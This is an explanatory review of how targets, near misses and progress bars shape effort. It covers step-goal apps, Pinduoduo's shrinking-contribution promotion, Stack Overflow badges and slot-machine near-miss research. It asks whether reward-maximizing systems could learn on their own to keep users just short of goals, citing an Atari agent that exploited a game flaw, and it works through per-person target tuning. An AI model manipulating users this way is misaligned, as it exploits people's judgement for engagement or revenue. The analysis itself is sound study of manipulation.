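# How Reward-Maximizing Systems Learn to Exploit Human Reference Points and Near-Miss Targets

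## What it would mean for a system to learn a manipulative target

Apps, games and employers often give people a number to reach, such as steps in a day, deliveries in a week or points before the next level. People tend to work harder as they get close to the number, and they dislike finishing just below it. Software now sets many of these targets, and some of it experiments with them, keeping whichever ones increase a measure such as time spent, tasks completed or money paid. Such software could in principle learn to exploit people by keeping the target slightly out of reach. This worry combines three claims that need separate evidence: that people respond to thresholds, that designers use them, and that a learning system has found a manipulative one by itself.

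A walking app called CalFit is a benign example of the basic process. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka et al., 2018) reports a ten-week trial of the app with 64 staff members at the University of California, Berkeley. Every morning the app sent each person a step goal for the day. Everyone had the same goals in the first week. After that, 30 people got a goal of 10,000 steps every day. For the other 34, an algorithm used each person's past goals and steps to estimate how that person responds to a goal, and each week it set the next week's daily goals to get as many steps as possible. Both groups walked less after an energetic first week, but the people with adjusted goals lost 390 steps a day and the others lost 1,350. The difference of 960 steps has a wide margin of error (95% confidence interval 90 to 1,830), so the trial is better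 evidence that the adjustment helped than of how much it helped.

### Systems, scores and targets

CalFit is a small reward-maximizing system, meaning software that chooses its actions to raise a measured score. Its actions are the goals it sets, and its score is the number of steps a person takes. Such a system picks its action in each situation using a rule called a policy, which people can write themselves or let software learn. *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* (Adams, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) used a written policy that ranks a person's step counts from the last nine days and sets the next day's goal at the 60th percentile. In the paper's worked example, that is the sixth-ranked count, 5,890, rounded up to 5,900.

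*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy learned in a Google trial that enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users. For one group, the software chose each day among twelve combinations of message theme and time of day, but it did not set targets. Its score was the difference between a person's steps in the 24 hours after the message and that person's usual count, and the researchers retrained it weekly on everyone's results. After two months, this group walked about 210 more steps a day than people who got no messages, but had no clear advantage over people who got random ones.

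Many commercial products instead score engagement, using measures such as minutes of use, sessions or return visits. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) describes the feed of an advertising-funded social network as such a system, where the time a user spends on the site each day can stand in for profit.

A target, or threshold, is a level of performance that triggers a reward, a change of status or a message. Reaching a CalFit goal brought a congratulatory notification and a green bar on the history page, while missing it left a red bar. A target a person has in mind often becomes their reference point, the level against which they judge a result as a gain or a loss. A walk of 9,800 steps is decent exercise, but it counts as a failure against a goal of 10,000. People tend to weigh such a shortfall more heavily than an equal surplus, which economists call loss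 aversion. Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, whose work supplied CalFit's algorithm, use a similar assumption in *Behavioral Analytics for Myopic Agents* (2017). In their model, falling short of the goal carries a penalty, and passing it brings no matching bonus. Meeting a goal also makes the person more responsive to later goals, and this responsiveness fades if they keep missing. A system that relies on this model therefore does better if people succeed fairly often.

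A near miss is a failure that looks or feels close to success. A near-miss target is one that a person or system has placed, or steered people's progress towards, so that they tend to fall just short. Frequent failure alone does not show that a target is of this kind. CalFit users with adjusted goals met 49% of them in the second week and 34% in the tenth, which Zhou and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the goals were challenging but manageable. A written rule for setting goals can make the failure rate easier to predict. For example, someone who kept to their usual pattern of walking would miss a 60th-percentile goal on about six days in ten. *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity* (Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch health app, SamenGezond, which sets the goal at the step count just below the median of the last four weeks. With 28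 days of data, the same steady walker would have reached that goal on about 16 of them. Identifying a near-miss target requires knowing how far short people fell and whether they keep falling just short as they improve.

### Where the target sits, and how fast progress comes

A system can influence someone chasing a target by moving the target or by changing how much progress each bit of effort brings.

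The step-goal apps and the Apple Watch use the first. According to Apple's user guide, the watch suggests goals every Monday based on the wearer's past performance. The wearer can change them, or pause them for up to 90 days without breaking an award streak. A reviewer at Cult of Mac found that the suggestions kept rising after each successful week until nobody could have kept up, and advised readers to start declining them at some point. This is one person's experience, but raising the goal after every success could easily lead to regular failure, even if nobody intended it. SamenGezond's rule prevents this by capping the goal at 8,000 steps.

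The second lever is harder to notice because the target doesn't move. Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping platform, ran a promotion in which users could get a product free if enough friends clicked to help. Wu (2022), in *Price-cutting falsehood! How to regulate the promotional activities of E-commerce platforms*, describes a game streamer's live attempt to win a phone this way in March 2022. His progress quickly reached 99.98%. At 99.999% the page showed him 10.52 gold coins short, and as more fans helped, each one's contribution shrank from 1 coin to 0.1 and then to 0.01. Closing that gap would have taken 11 helpers at the first rate and 1,052 at the last. He gave up after nearly two hours. Customer service told him that success was partly random and that the system might treat too many helpers as fake clicks. Nearly two hours after the stream ended, he received a notice that he had won, and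 the company denied that the attempt had failed.

A lawyer, Liu Yuhang, had got stuck at 99.1% a year earlier and sued Pinduoduo for fraud. The company told the court that the page could not show every digit and had shortened a percentage with at least six decimal places. Xinmin Evening News (2022) reported that in July 2022 the court in Shanghai's Changning district rejected the fraud claim but held that the company had infringed his right to know, and awarded him 400 yuan.

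### Who or what found the target

Suppose the users of a product keep finishing just short of a reward. A person may have designed it that way, or may have chosen that design from the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to random groups of users and keeps the version that scores best. Or a learning algorithm may have arrived at it on its own, given only a range of possible actions and a score to raise. The users' results could look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

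If people designed the target, the evidence would be a specification, a message between colleagues or a formula in the code, and the pattern should be present from the day the feature launched. Pinduoduo's coins shrank by factors of ten, which looks more like a formula than something an algorithm learned, though Wu's account does not establish which it was.

If the target came out of A/B tests, the company should have records of someone writing a near-miss version, the score rising, and someone deciding to keep it. Nobody involved has to understand why it worked. Albanie and colleagues describe a parallel from the 2016 US presidential election, when companies seeking ad revenue found by trial and error that fake political stories drew many clicks, and then produced as many such stories as they could.

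Showing that an algorithm learned to produce near misses on its own takes more evidence. An investigator would need to know which actions the system could take, what score its training rewarded, and how its policy behaved before and after training. Near misses should be no more common than chance at the start and should increase during training, without anyone having added them as a rule or a test version. Retraining the same system on a different score, such as users' satisfaction a month later, should make them less common.

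CalFit meets part of this standard. Its algorithm calculated each person's goals from their record, without a human choosing the numbers. But its designers had decided what it would control and maximize, and nothing in the trial suggests that the goals were manipulative. Albanie and colleagues argue that a feed algorithm could go further and develop manipulative strategies that its operator never intended. They support this by analogy with a system that learned to play an Atari boxing game and won by trapping its opponent in a corner, exploiting a weakness in the game that it found through training. They offer no observed case of a feed algorithm exploiting a person in this way.

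In practice, testing and learning are hard to separate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) points out that repeated retraining and tuning also push a product towards a higher score, even without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A company that runs hundreds of A/B tests a year and automatically keeps the winning versions is operating something close to a slow learning algorithm.

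Regulators can sometimes have a manipulative feature removed without knowing whether a person designed it or a system learned it. The online marketplace Temu agreed in November 2026 to remove games such as "spin the wheel", which users had to play before they could shop, from its European site and app, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). Preventing such features is harder, because a ban on designing near-miss targets does not stop a system from finding them through training.

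### Four tests of manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works through a weakness in a person's judgement and that the person would reject if they understood it. Scholars have not agreed on a more exact definition. Carroll and colleagues sort the competing definitions along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not require a case to satisfy all four, but each axis can be used to test whether a suspect target is manipulative.

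The first test is whether the system has an incentive to behave this way. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. If people who fall just short come back for more sessions than people who succeed, a system rewarded for the number of sessions has an incentive to produce near misses, though it may not learn to do so.

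Franklin and colleagues take up a definition of intent that does not require a state of mind. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This helps separate accidental near misses from systematic ones. A badly tuned rule will leave some people just short by chance. Chance is a poor explanation, however, if the target rises with each person's ability so that the shortfall persists, and stops doing so once near misses no longer raise the system's score. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests a more legal route, inferring intent from the designers' aims or from effects that they could have foreseen. It acknowledges that this becomes more complicated when a deep learning system acts autonomously from its designer, which is the situation when an algorithm has found a target unaided.

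Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the influence works. People can usually see the target, but not the reason for it or the rate at which their effort turns into progress. Some definitions rest mainly on covertness, including the one in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. But Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* notes that clear cases of manipulation often involve nothing covert, and Franklin and colleagues accept covertness as a good proxy that sometimes backfires. Near misses support this objection, since a person can know that a fairground game favours the house and still pay for another go after almost winning.

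The influence harms a person when it leaves them with less money, less time or more exhaustion than they would have had without it. Consent also matters. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that changes someone's beliefs by teaching them maths, which the person has asked it to do. CalFit's participants likewise had to say, before joining, that they wanted to be more active, and they agreed in writing to take part.

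### A coach's goal and a goal kept out of reach

A coach sets a 50-minute goal for a runner who covers ten kilometres in 52 minutes, and the runner misses it for several weeks. The coach has an incentive, since faster runners bring in new clients, and intends to change what the runner does. The tests of incentive and intent therefore do little to distinguish good coaching from manipulation, and the distinction depends mostly on covertness and harm. The runner knows that the goal is a stretch and why the coach chose it, and can ask for an easier one. Some apps come close to this. *Personalized app-based coaching for improving physical activity in heart failure* describes a trial in which an app adjusts each patient's step goal weekly, based on the previous week's steps and the patient's willingness to raise the goal. Adams and colleagues told their participants that each goal held for one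 day only and that the next could go up, go down or stay the same.

Suppose the same runner uses an app that earns money from every training session. When the runner gets down to 50 minutes and 20 seconds, the app changes the goal to 49:30, and it makes a similar change each time the runner gets close. Or it sets a fixed goal in points but awards fewer points per kilometre as the runner nears it. The runner may well get faster, but they are also paying for extra sessions because the app's policy keeps delaying their success to bring in revenue. Few runners would agree to this if someone explained it to them. In any single week, the coach's goal and the app's goal could be the same number, so telling them apart requires a record of many goals and what happened to each one as the runner got close.

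## How a target changes effort

A step goal can change how far people walk because it changes how the last steps feel. The standard account of this feeling is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Their value function is a curve that shows how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as the goal. Loss aversion makes the curve steeper below the reference point than above it. The curve also flattens in both directions away from that point, which economists call diminishing sensitivity. The difference between missing the goal by 1 step and by 2 therefore feels larger than the difference between missing it by 101 and by 102.

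A common formula for the curve is v(z) = z^α for gains and v(z) = −λ(−z)^α for losses, where z is the outcome minus the reference point. The exponent α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the curve flattens (at 1 it doesn't flatten), and λ sets how strong loss aversion is. If λ is 2, a shortfall hurts twice as much as an equal surplus pleases.

### A worked example

The simplest case leaves out the flattening, so that the value function is two straight lines meeting in a kink at the target. Suppose each unit of effort, e, brings someone one unit of benefit, such as fitness or pay. Effort costs them e²/2, so each unit is more tiring than the last. Without a target their payoff is e − e²/2, which peaks at an effort of 1, where a little more effort costs exactly as much as it brings in. Now give them a target, r:

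U(e) = e + g(e − r) − e²/2, where g(z) = z for gains and 2z for losses.

While the person is short of the target, each extra unit of effort brings one unit of benefit and removes two units of felt loss. The burden of an extra unit equals the current effort, e, so continuing is worthwhile until e reaches 3. Past the target, each extra unit brings one unit of benefit and one of satisfaction, so continuing is worthwhile only until e reaches 2. A target below 2 therefore leads to an effort of 2, and a target between 2 and 3 leads to an effort equal to the target. If the target is above 3, the person stops at 3 and falls short.

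| Target | Effort | Payoff without feelings about the target | Feelings about the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.625 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −1.5 | −2 | −3.5 |

With a target of 3, the person does three times as much work as with no target, and their payoff, leaving feelings aside, falls from 0.5 to −1.5. But someone with an easy target of 1 beats it comfortably and feels better than they would with no target. The example assumes that people do the right amount of work when left alone. Someone who walks less than they would like to, as CalFit's participants said they did, may benefit from a push.

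Nothing described so far gives a system a reason to produce near misses. Targets of 3, 3.1 and 10 all get the same effort, so a system scored on effort alone would do equally well with any of them. That changes if the operator has to pay for a prize whenever a person succeeds, because a target of 3.1 then gets the same work without the expense, at least from people who care more about the number than the prize.

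People can also leave. If deleting the app removes the target and restores the payoff of 0.5, the person in the example should delete it whenever the target is above 1.5. A hard target works only on people who stay. They may stay because they don't foresee how it will feel or because they depend on the app for income.

The kink also explains why people bunch at the target. Suppose people differ in stamina, a, and effort e costs them e²/(2a). Each person is willing to raise their effort up to 3a while short of the target, but only up to 2a once past it. With a target of 3, everyone whose stamina is between 1 and 1.5 finishes at exactly 3. If these people weighed losses and gains equally, they would spread out between 2 and 3.

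Marathon times show this pattern. Allen, Dechow, Pope and Wu (2017) examined nearly ten million finishing times and found that they bunch at round numbers such as four hours, partly because runners adjust their effort near the finish. Marathons are a cleaner test than most because few runners get anything for finishing in 3:59 instead of 4:01. A cash bonus at a threshold would cause bunching even in people with no loss aversion, since stopping one unit short would mean losing the money. The same reasoning lies behind the long argument over whether taxi drivers go home once they have earned a day's usual income.

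### The pull of the last few steps

If the value function is linear on each side of the target, each unit of progress toward the target brings the same relief at any distance. With diminishing sensitivity, the relief grows as the target gets closer. If α = ½ and λ = 2, missing the target by z units feels like a loss of 2√z. Someone nine units short feels a loss of 6, and one more unit of progress reduces it to about 5.66, a relief of 0.34. The final unit reduces the loss from 2 to 0, which is nearly six times as much relief. Past the target, the first extra unit adds a satisfaction of 1 and the second only 0.41. Effort should therefore rise as the person approaches the target, which is the goal gradient, and drop once they have passed it. A distant target should motivate little effort, so some people may never start.

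Heath, Larrick and Wu argued in "Goals as Reference Points" (1999) that people's own goals act as reference points. Au and Feldman repeated and extended their work in *Revisiting "Goals as Reference Points"* (2024). FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, reports that the replication succeeded. It lists strong support for the idea that people are more willing to exert effort for a near goal than a distant one, and that closer subgoals make them more likely to reach the overall goal.

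The best-known evidence on people's actual effort, rather than their willingness, comes from a café at an American university. In *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) tracked customers whose cards earned them a free coffee after ten purchases, using hidden serial numbers to date each stamp. Across 949 completed cards, the average wait between purchases shrank by 20%, or 0.7 days, from the start of the card to the end. Customers finished a card in 24.6 days on average, but would have taken 29.4 days at their initial pace.

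The 110 people who went on to a second card slowed down again at the start of it, which suggests that they had not simply been getting used to the café or to caffeine. Their waits had fallen to 2.2 and then 2.1 days at the end of the first card, and went back up to 3.1 and 2.7 days before falling again. Another 42 customers were paid a flat $20 to carry a similar card that could not earn a coffee, and they slowed down as it filled up. Some customers with ordinary cards also slowed down, and when the researchers bought back 73 unfinished ones, they found no overall acceleration on them. The 20% therefore applies to people who finish a card, and the average customer who picks one up probably speeds up less.

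Customers also have a sensible reason to speed up near a reward. With one stamp to go, a single coffee is enough to earn the whole reward, and the reward comes soon. To separate this from the psychological effect of being near a target, Kivetz and colleagues randomly gave 108 customers either an ordinary ten-stamp card or a twelve-stamp card with two stamps already on it. Both groups had to buy ten coffees. The group with the head start finished in 12.7 days, and the other group in 15.6.

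Both groups needed ten more stamps, so a sensible customer would have ignored the two free ones. For the same reason, the value function does not explain the difference if people measure their shortfall in stamps. Kivetz and colleagues concluded that people judge the distance to a target as a share of the whole. The ordinary card starts with 100% of the distance left, and the card with the head start with 83%. Any system that controls a progress bar can therefore make people feel closer to a target without bringing them any closer, as the 99.98% on Pinduoduo's page presumably did.

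A second dataset in the same paper involved a more tedious task. A company offered a $25 Amazon certificate for rating 51 songs online, which took nearly three and a half hours at about four minutes per song. People came back sooner and rated more songs per visit as they approached the 51st. But selection may explain some of the increase in songs per visit. The researchers left out 114 certificates that people had earned in one sitting, which removed the longest first visits and so made later visits look longer by comparison. The coffee experiment avoids this problem because it compared randomly assigned cards.

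Kivetz and colleagues also found that people who sped up more towards their first reward were more likely to start on another, and started sooner. A company could use this to predict which customers will leave. The finding does not show that making people speed up would keep them, since people who like coffee, or like winning things, might speed up and come back anyway.

### Which numbers people chase

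A number on a screen affects effort only if people treat it as their reference point, and they may instead use something else, such as what they expect to get. *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Falk and colleagues, 2009) had people do a task for either piece-rate earnings or a fixed payment, and varied what they could expect to receive. If people compare their earnings with the fixed payment they might have had, a larger fixed payment should make them work more, even though it doesn't make the work more valuable. People with higher expectations did work longer, and earned more. An app may be able to have a similar effect by telling users what people like them usually achieve.

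In the worked example, people just short of a reference point try harder than people just past it, because an extra unit of effort is worth 3 below the target and 2 above it. Some evidence from sport supports this. Professional golfers putt better for par, the standard number of shots for a hole, than for one shot under par. One well-known study found that basketball teams slightly behind at half-time were more likely to win, but later researchers could not reproduce this in several other settings.

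Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025) review this evidence in *Varying reference-point salience* and add a contrary case from ski jumping. Fifty men qualify for a World Cup event, and the best 30 after the first round go on to the final, where the prize money is. A jumper who came 30th in qualifying therefore has reason to expect to reach the final, while one who came 31st has reason to expect to miss it. Their qualifying scores no longer count, and they differ little in ability.

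A rule change makes this case useful. Until the 2016–17 season, the top ten in the standings skipped qualifying, so the jumper who was effectively 30th appeared on the list as number 20. From the next season everyone had to qualify, and the 30th jumper appeared as number 30. The athletes could work out their true position in both periods, but their position was much more obvious after the change.

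Before the change, jumpers ranked 30th were 7.5 percentage points more likely to reach the final than those ranked 31st, a difference that chance could easily explain. After it, the gap was 29.5 percentage points. When Krumer and colleagues compared ranks 26–30 with ranks 31–35, the gap was smaller, at 18.7 percentage points, but still much larger than chance would be likely to produce. These two groups also differed by an average of 4.3 points for distance, which judges do not award at their discretion.

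Krumer and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion around an expectation. The man in 30th place expects to reach the final and could lose his place, while the man in 31st could only gain a place he did not expect. Between the two periods, the success rate of ranks 26–30 rose from 54% to 66%. The rate for ranks 31–35 rose by about half as much, and that increase could be due to chance. This gives little support to the idea that near misses increase effort, at least when people have come to expect failure.

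The study offers only suggestive evidence about salience. The narrowest comparison after the rule change rests on 89 jumps, and the direct test of whether the gap grew gives p-values between 0.044 and 0.081. Still, the idea is plausible and easy to apply. An app that shows "200 steps to go" turns a number that people might otherwise ignore into a reference point.

### Badges and the phantom bump

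Online badges provide a much larger record of people approaching thresholds. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users receive a "Civic Duty" badge after voting on 300 posts and an "Electorate" badge after voting on 600 questions. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) aligned users' records by the day they earned one of these badges, including everyone who had been active for at least 60 days before and after. Average voting rose well before that day, then fell almost immediately to near its old level. Before earning the Electorate badge, users also shifted some of their votes from answers to questions, which is what the badge rewards.

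Their explanation does not depend on loss aversion. In their model, each user has a preferred mix of activities, including everything they do away from the site, and loses utility by departing from it. A badge has some value, but the user may leave the site for good after any action, before earning it. As the badge gets closer, the user becomes more likely to reach it, so giving up more utility to earn it becomes worthwhile. Ordinary impatience can therefore produce a goal gradient.

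Anderson and colleagues then used the model to work out where a site should put its badges, and found that the best position was often surprisingly hard to reach. A badge stops motivating people once they earn it, so they recommended spreading out several badges, with some far off. A designer can therefore have a reason to set distant targets without misleading anyone.

*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) found the same rise and fall in editing on two sister sites, one about the Ubuntu operating system and the other about the typesetting program LaTeX. It also lined up the data by days before and after the badge, which is a problem.

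People's average activity can jump on the day they earn a badge even if they ignore badges entirely. For example, suppose a badge is awarded for the 600th vote, and each person casts 10 votes on half of all days, chosen at random, and none on the rest, for an average of 5 a day. They can only reach the 600th vote on a day when they vote, so they always cast 10 votes on the day they earn the badge. When the records of thousands of such people are aligned by badge day, average activity on that day is double its usual level.

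Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites*. If a person's daily activity varies at random around a steady average, and a badge takes many actions to earn, their expected activity on the day they earn it is the average plus the variance divided by the average. In the example, the average is 5 and the variance is 25, so the expected activity is 5 + 25/5 = 10. The phantom bump is larger for people with more irregular habits.

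The proof assumes that a person's activity on one day is independent of their activity on other days, and in that case the bump lasts a single day. Real people have busy weeks, which would spread the bump out, but roughly equally before and after the badge. Anderson and colleagues found a long climb followed by a sudden drop, which is hard to produce this way. The artefact probably inflates the peak without explaining the whole pattern.

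Hoernle and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 5,701 people who earned the Electorate badge between 2017 and 2019 to estimate how many changed their behaviour around it. They estimated that 63% carried on as usual. The rise in the average came mostly from two groups that together made up about a third of the people. About 20% voted more per active day before the badge and then returned to a normal level, while 13.5% voted both more often and more heavily before dropping to almost nothing. The remaining few kept up a low rate and then gradually stopped.

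The share was smaller still for reputation points, which unlock privileges such as seeing how many people voted for and against a post. Around the 1,000-point threshold, 96% of users showed no change. In a survey of 70 users, only 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part, though most said the privileges motivated them to seek a higher score. Hoernle and colleagues suggest that rewards may keep people involved without making them work harder just before they earn one. Their method would not detect that effect, or a user who earned one badge and immediately began working towards the next at the same pace.

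The 13.5% who worked more until they earned the badge and then almost stopped are the group most relevant to a system that maximizes engagement. Hoernle and colleagues suggest that further badges with higher thresholds might keep such people going. Delaying the badge would be a less scrupulous way to do this.

### Why one target does not suit everyone

The worked example assumed that losses count double for everyone. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, tested whether people differ in how they weigh losses. They asked 500 people at the University of California, San Diego, how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at 30 different rates of pay. Some rates were certain, such as 20 cents a row. Others had the same average but were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. Someone who dreads ending up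 with 10 cents after hoping for 30 will offer to do less at the uncertain rate, and the size of the reduction gives an estimate of λ.

Among the 453 people whose answers allowed an estimate, the average λ was 1.65, but 29% had a value below 1, meaning they gave more weight to gains than to losses. The individual estimates are rough. Half were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, 39% were clearly loss-averse and 11% were clearly gain-seeking. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite work by Chapman and others that put the share of gain-seekers at 22% on average in earlier laboratory studies and at up to 59% in the general population. The same work found that these attitudes are stable over time.

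The researchers then tested whether λ predicts how people respond to a change in expectations. Each person chose how much to transcribe, with an even chance of being paid by the row or receiving a fixed sum regardless of work. The fixed sum was likely to be $20 in one version and nothing in the other. On average, people offered to do about 26% more when the $20 was likely, and those with a higher λ tended to respond more strongly. The correlation was only 0.18, so λ was a weak predictor of an individual's response.

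This helps explain why some earlier experiments found that expectations raise effort, while others found little effect or the reverse. If some people respond positively and others negatively, the average depends on who takes part. The theory also predicts that gain-seekers will work less when they expect more. There were two experiments, one on effort and one on exchanging goods, and gain-seekers behaved as the theory predicted in only one of them.

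A business that profits from effort can use these differences by setting each person a separate target. Take the loss-averse person from the worked example, with a λ of 2, and add a gain-seeker with a λ of 0.5. An extra unit of effort is worth 1.5 to the gain-seeker below a target and 2 above it. The gain-seeker therefore does 2 units of work if the target is 1.75 or less, but only 1.5 if it is higher. The single target that gets the most work from the pair is 3, which gets 3 units from the loss-averse person and 1.5 from the gain-seeker, a total of 4.5. Giving the loss-averse person a target of 3 and the gain-seeker a target of 1.5 gets 5 units, or 11% more. The gain-seeker is also happier, since they now beat their target, but the loss-averse person still has a target of 3 and a payoff of −1.5.

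The target that gets the most effort from a person depends on what that person can do, because of diminishing sensitivity: progress matters less to people the further they are from a target. A goal of 10,000 steps strongly motivates someone who has walked 9,000 but has little effect on someone who has walked 3,000. If the value function were straight instead and everyone were loss-averse, one impossibly high target would get the most effort from everybody, and personal targets would add nothing. The best target also depends on whether the person responds to targets at all, which most of Stack Overflow's badge earners apparently did not.

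By trying different targets on each person, a system can exploit this without measuring anyone's λ. Thirty decisions were too few to classify half of the San Diego participants, but a step counter or delivery app can record that many in a month and keep recording for years.

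## Whether near misses keep people playing

The evidence so far concerns people approaching a target. A reward-maximizing system benefits from producing near misses only if people who fall just short also carry on longer, spend more or come back sooner than people who miss by a wide margin. Most of the research on this comes from gambling, where experimenters can replace a wide miss with a near miss without changing what anyone wins.

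### Misses that teach and misses that don't

A basketball player whose free throw bounces off the rim learns that the throw was nearly right and that a small adjustment may be enough next time. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, contrast this with a slot machine, which runs through about 1,000 random numbers a second and uses the current one when the player bets. Two cherries and a lemon look a lot like three cherries, but they don't make three cherries more likely on the next spin, and practice doesn't help.

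Step goals and delivery bonuses usually resemble the free throw. Someone who walks 9,800 steps has good reason to think that 10,000 is within reach. This holds only while the target and the rate of progress stay the same. If an app raises the goal whenever the person gets close, or shrinks each contribution as Pinduoduo's promotion did, the last result looks like feedback on the person's performance but is a poor guide to how much more effort success will take. Puzzle games mix luck with skill, so a near miss there may be partly informative.

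### Why a loss might encourage people

The oldest explanation is conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly accompanies a reward becomes rewarding itself. Cherries appear when people win, so two cherries might feel like a small win. The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed this in 1953, and Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, quote his remark that "this reinforcement costs the owner of the device nothing". Pisklak and colleagues object that later research has undermined the theory behind this explanation. To become rewarding, a signal must help predict a reward, not just accompany it, and a near miss on an ordinary slot machine doesn't help predict a win.

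Another possible explanation is an illusion of control, in which gamblers treat a game of chance as a game of skill and take a near miss as a sign that they are improving. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, suggest that slot machines exploit a learning system that evolved for tasks like target practice, where a near miss is evidence of progress. If so, near misses should affect players more when they have made some choice in the game.

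The third explanation is frustration. According to *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* (Stange, Graydon and Dixon, 2016), just missing a jackpot is both unpleasant and arousing, so the player wants to get to the next game as quickly as possible. In Skinner's account, a near miss works like a small win, so gamblers should enjoy it and pause, as they tend to after a win. If near misses work through frustration instead, gamblers should dislike them and speed up.

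### Wanting to continue

Clark and colleagues tested the illusion of control with 40 student volunteers and a two-reel slot machine. The player picked a symbol on the left reel for half of the 60 spins, and the computer picked for the other half. The player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same symbol. On a near miss, it stopped one position away. Wins made up a sixth of the spins and near misses a third, as they would on a fair reel with six symbols.

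When players had picked the symbol themselves, they rated near misses as less pleasant than other losses but said near misses made them want to continue more. When the computer had picked it, near misses reduced their desire to continue. Near misses were also more motivating when the symbol stopped just past the winning position than when it stopped just short. Both results fit the illusion of control better than the idea that anything resembling a win is rewarding, since the symbols ended up equally close in each case. But players could only report their desire to continue, not act on it, because everyone played the same number of spins. They also couldn't lose money, and everyone left with £5.

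Clark and colleagues also scanned the brains of 15 other volunteers. Near misses increased activity in the ventral striatum and anterior insula, which also responded to wins. This happened whether the player or the computer had chosen the symbol, although in the first group near misses had increased the desire to continue only when the player had chosen it. Activity in reward-related areas is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether people keep playing.

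Studies that record electrical activity from the scalp are no more decisive. *Neurophysiological correlates of near-wins in gambling* (Dores, Peixoto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 of them. Wins produced the largest P300, a brain wave that researchers use as a sign of attention. In some studies, near misses produced a larger P300 than other losses did. In the three studies that compared problem gamblers with other people, only the problem gamblers showed this difference. Dores and colleagues concluded that the studies' methods were too inconsistent to settle anything.

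Scratch cards allow a more direct test, because people can decide whether to buy another one. Stange and colleagues gave students two free cards. Everyone won $5 on the first, and the last game on the second was either an ordinary loss or a near miss for a $100 prize. Near misses increased the urge to gamble, which students rated from 0 to 100. Each student could then spend $2 of the winnings on another card. Of the 33 students who had a near miss, 12 bought one (36%), compared with 8 of the 31 who had an ordinary loss (26%). Chance could easily explain that difference. A more suggestive result was that buyers in the near-miss group had reported a much stronger urge than non-buyers (61 against 35), while in the other group the urge made no difference.

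Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, repeated the experiment with 137 students and preregistered predictions. This time another card cost the whole $5. Near misses again increased the urge to gamble (35, compared with 26 after an ordinary loss). But only 16% of people bought a card after a near miss, compared with 21% after an ordinary loss, and the link between urge and buying did not reappear. People who bought a card after a near miss were no more prone to the illusion of control than those who didn't.

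Across the two experiments, 23 of 102 people bought a card after a near miss and 22 of 99 after an ordinary loss, about 22% in both cases. With numbers this small, a true difference of ten percentage points either way is possible. Each person also saw only one near miss, whereas a real scratch card often contains several.

### The 30% claim

Writers on gambling often say that near misses prolong play most when they occur on about 30% of spins. The number comes from an experiment by Kassinove and Schare (2001), which Pisklak and colleagues examine. People played a simulated four-reel slot machine for money, with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After 50 spins the machine stopped producing wins or near misses, and people could keep playing for as long as they liked (an extinction test). The 30% group played another 10.3 spins on average, compared with 5.9 in the 15% group and 6.7 in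 the 45% group.

Kassinove and Schare suggested that near misses at 15% were too rare to become associated with winning, while those at 45% occurred too often without a win. The same reasoning could explain a peak at almost any rate. The gap between the groups was also only about four spins, and a few very persistent people may have produced much of it. In the 30% group, the standard deviation was 11.5 spins, which was larger than the average. Because the number of spins can't go below zero, this implies that some people played much more than the rest. Pisklak and colleagues also find it puzzling that the effect appeared after the near misses had stopped, since near misses were supposed to keep people playing. When asked afterwards, the three groups were equally willing to come back and play again.

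Later experiments did not find the same peak. MacLin and colleagues (2007) offered gamblers three machines with the same three near-miss rates, and persistence was highest at 45%, though the differences were not statistically significant. Ghezzi and colleagues (2006) found an effect of the near-miss rate on persistence in only one of three experiments, where the most effective rate was 66%.

Papers still repeat the claim. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* presents 30% as an established finding and cites MacLin's experiment. King-Parker and Sharman (2026) also rely on that figure in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*. They simulated 22,000 roulette spins under 11 betting strategies and suggested that strategies with near-miss rates well above or below 30% would make people less persistent. The simulation had no human players, so it could not test this.

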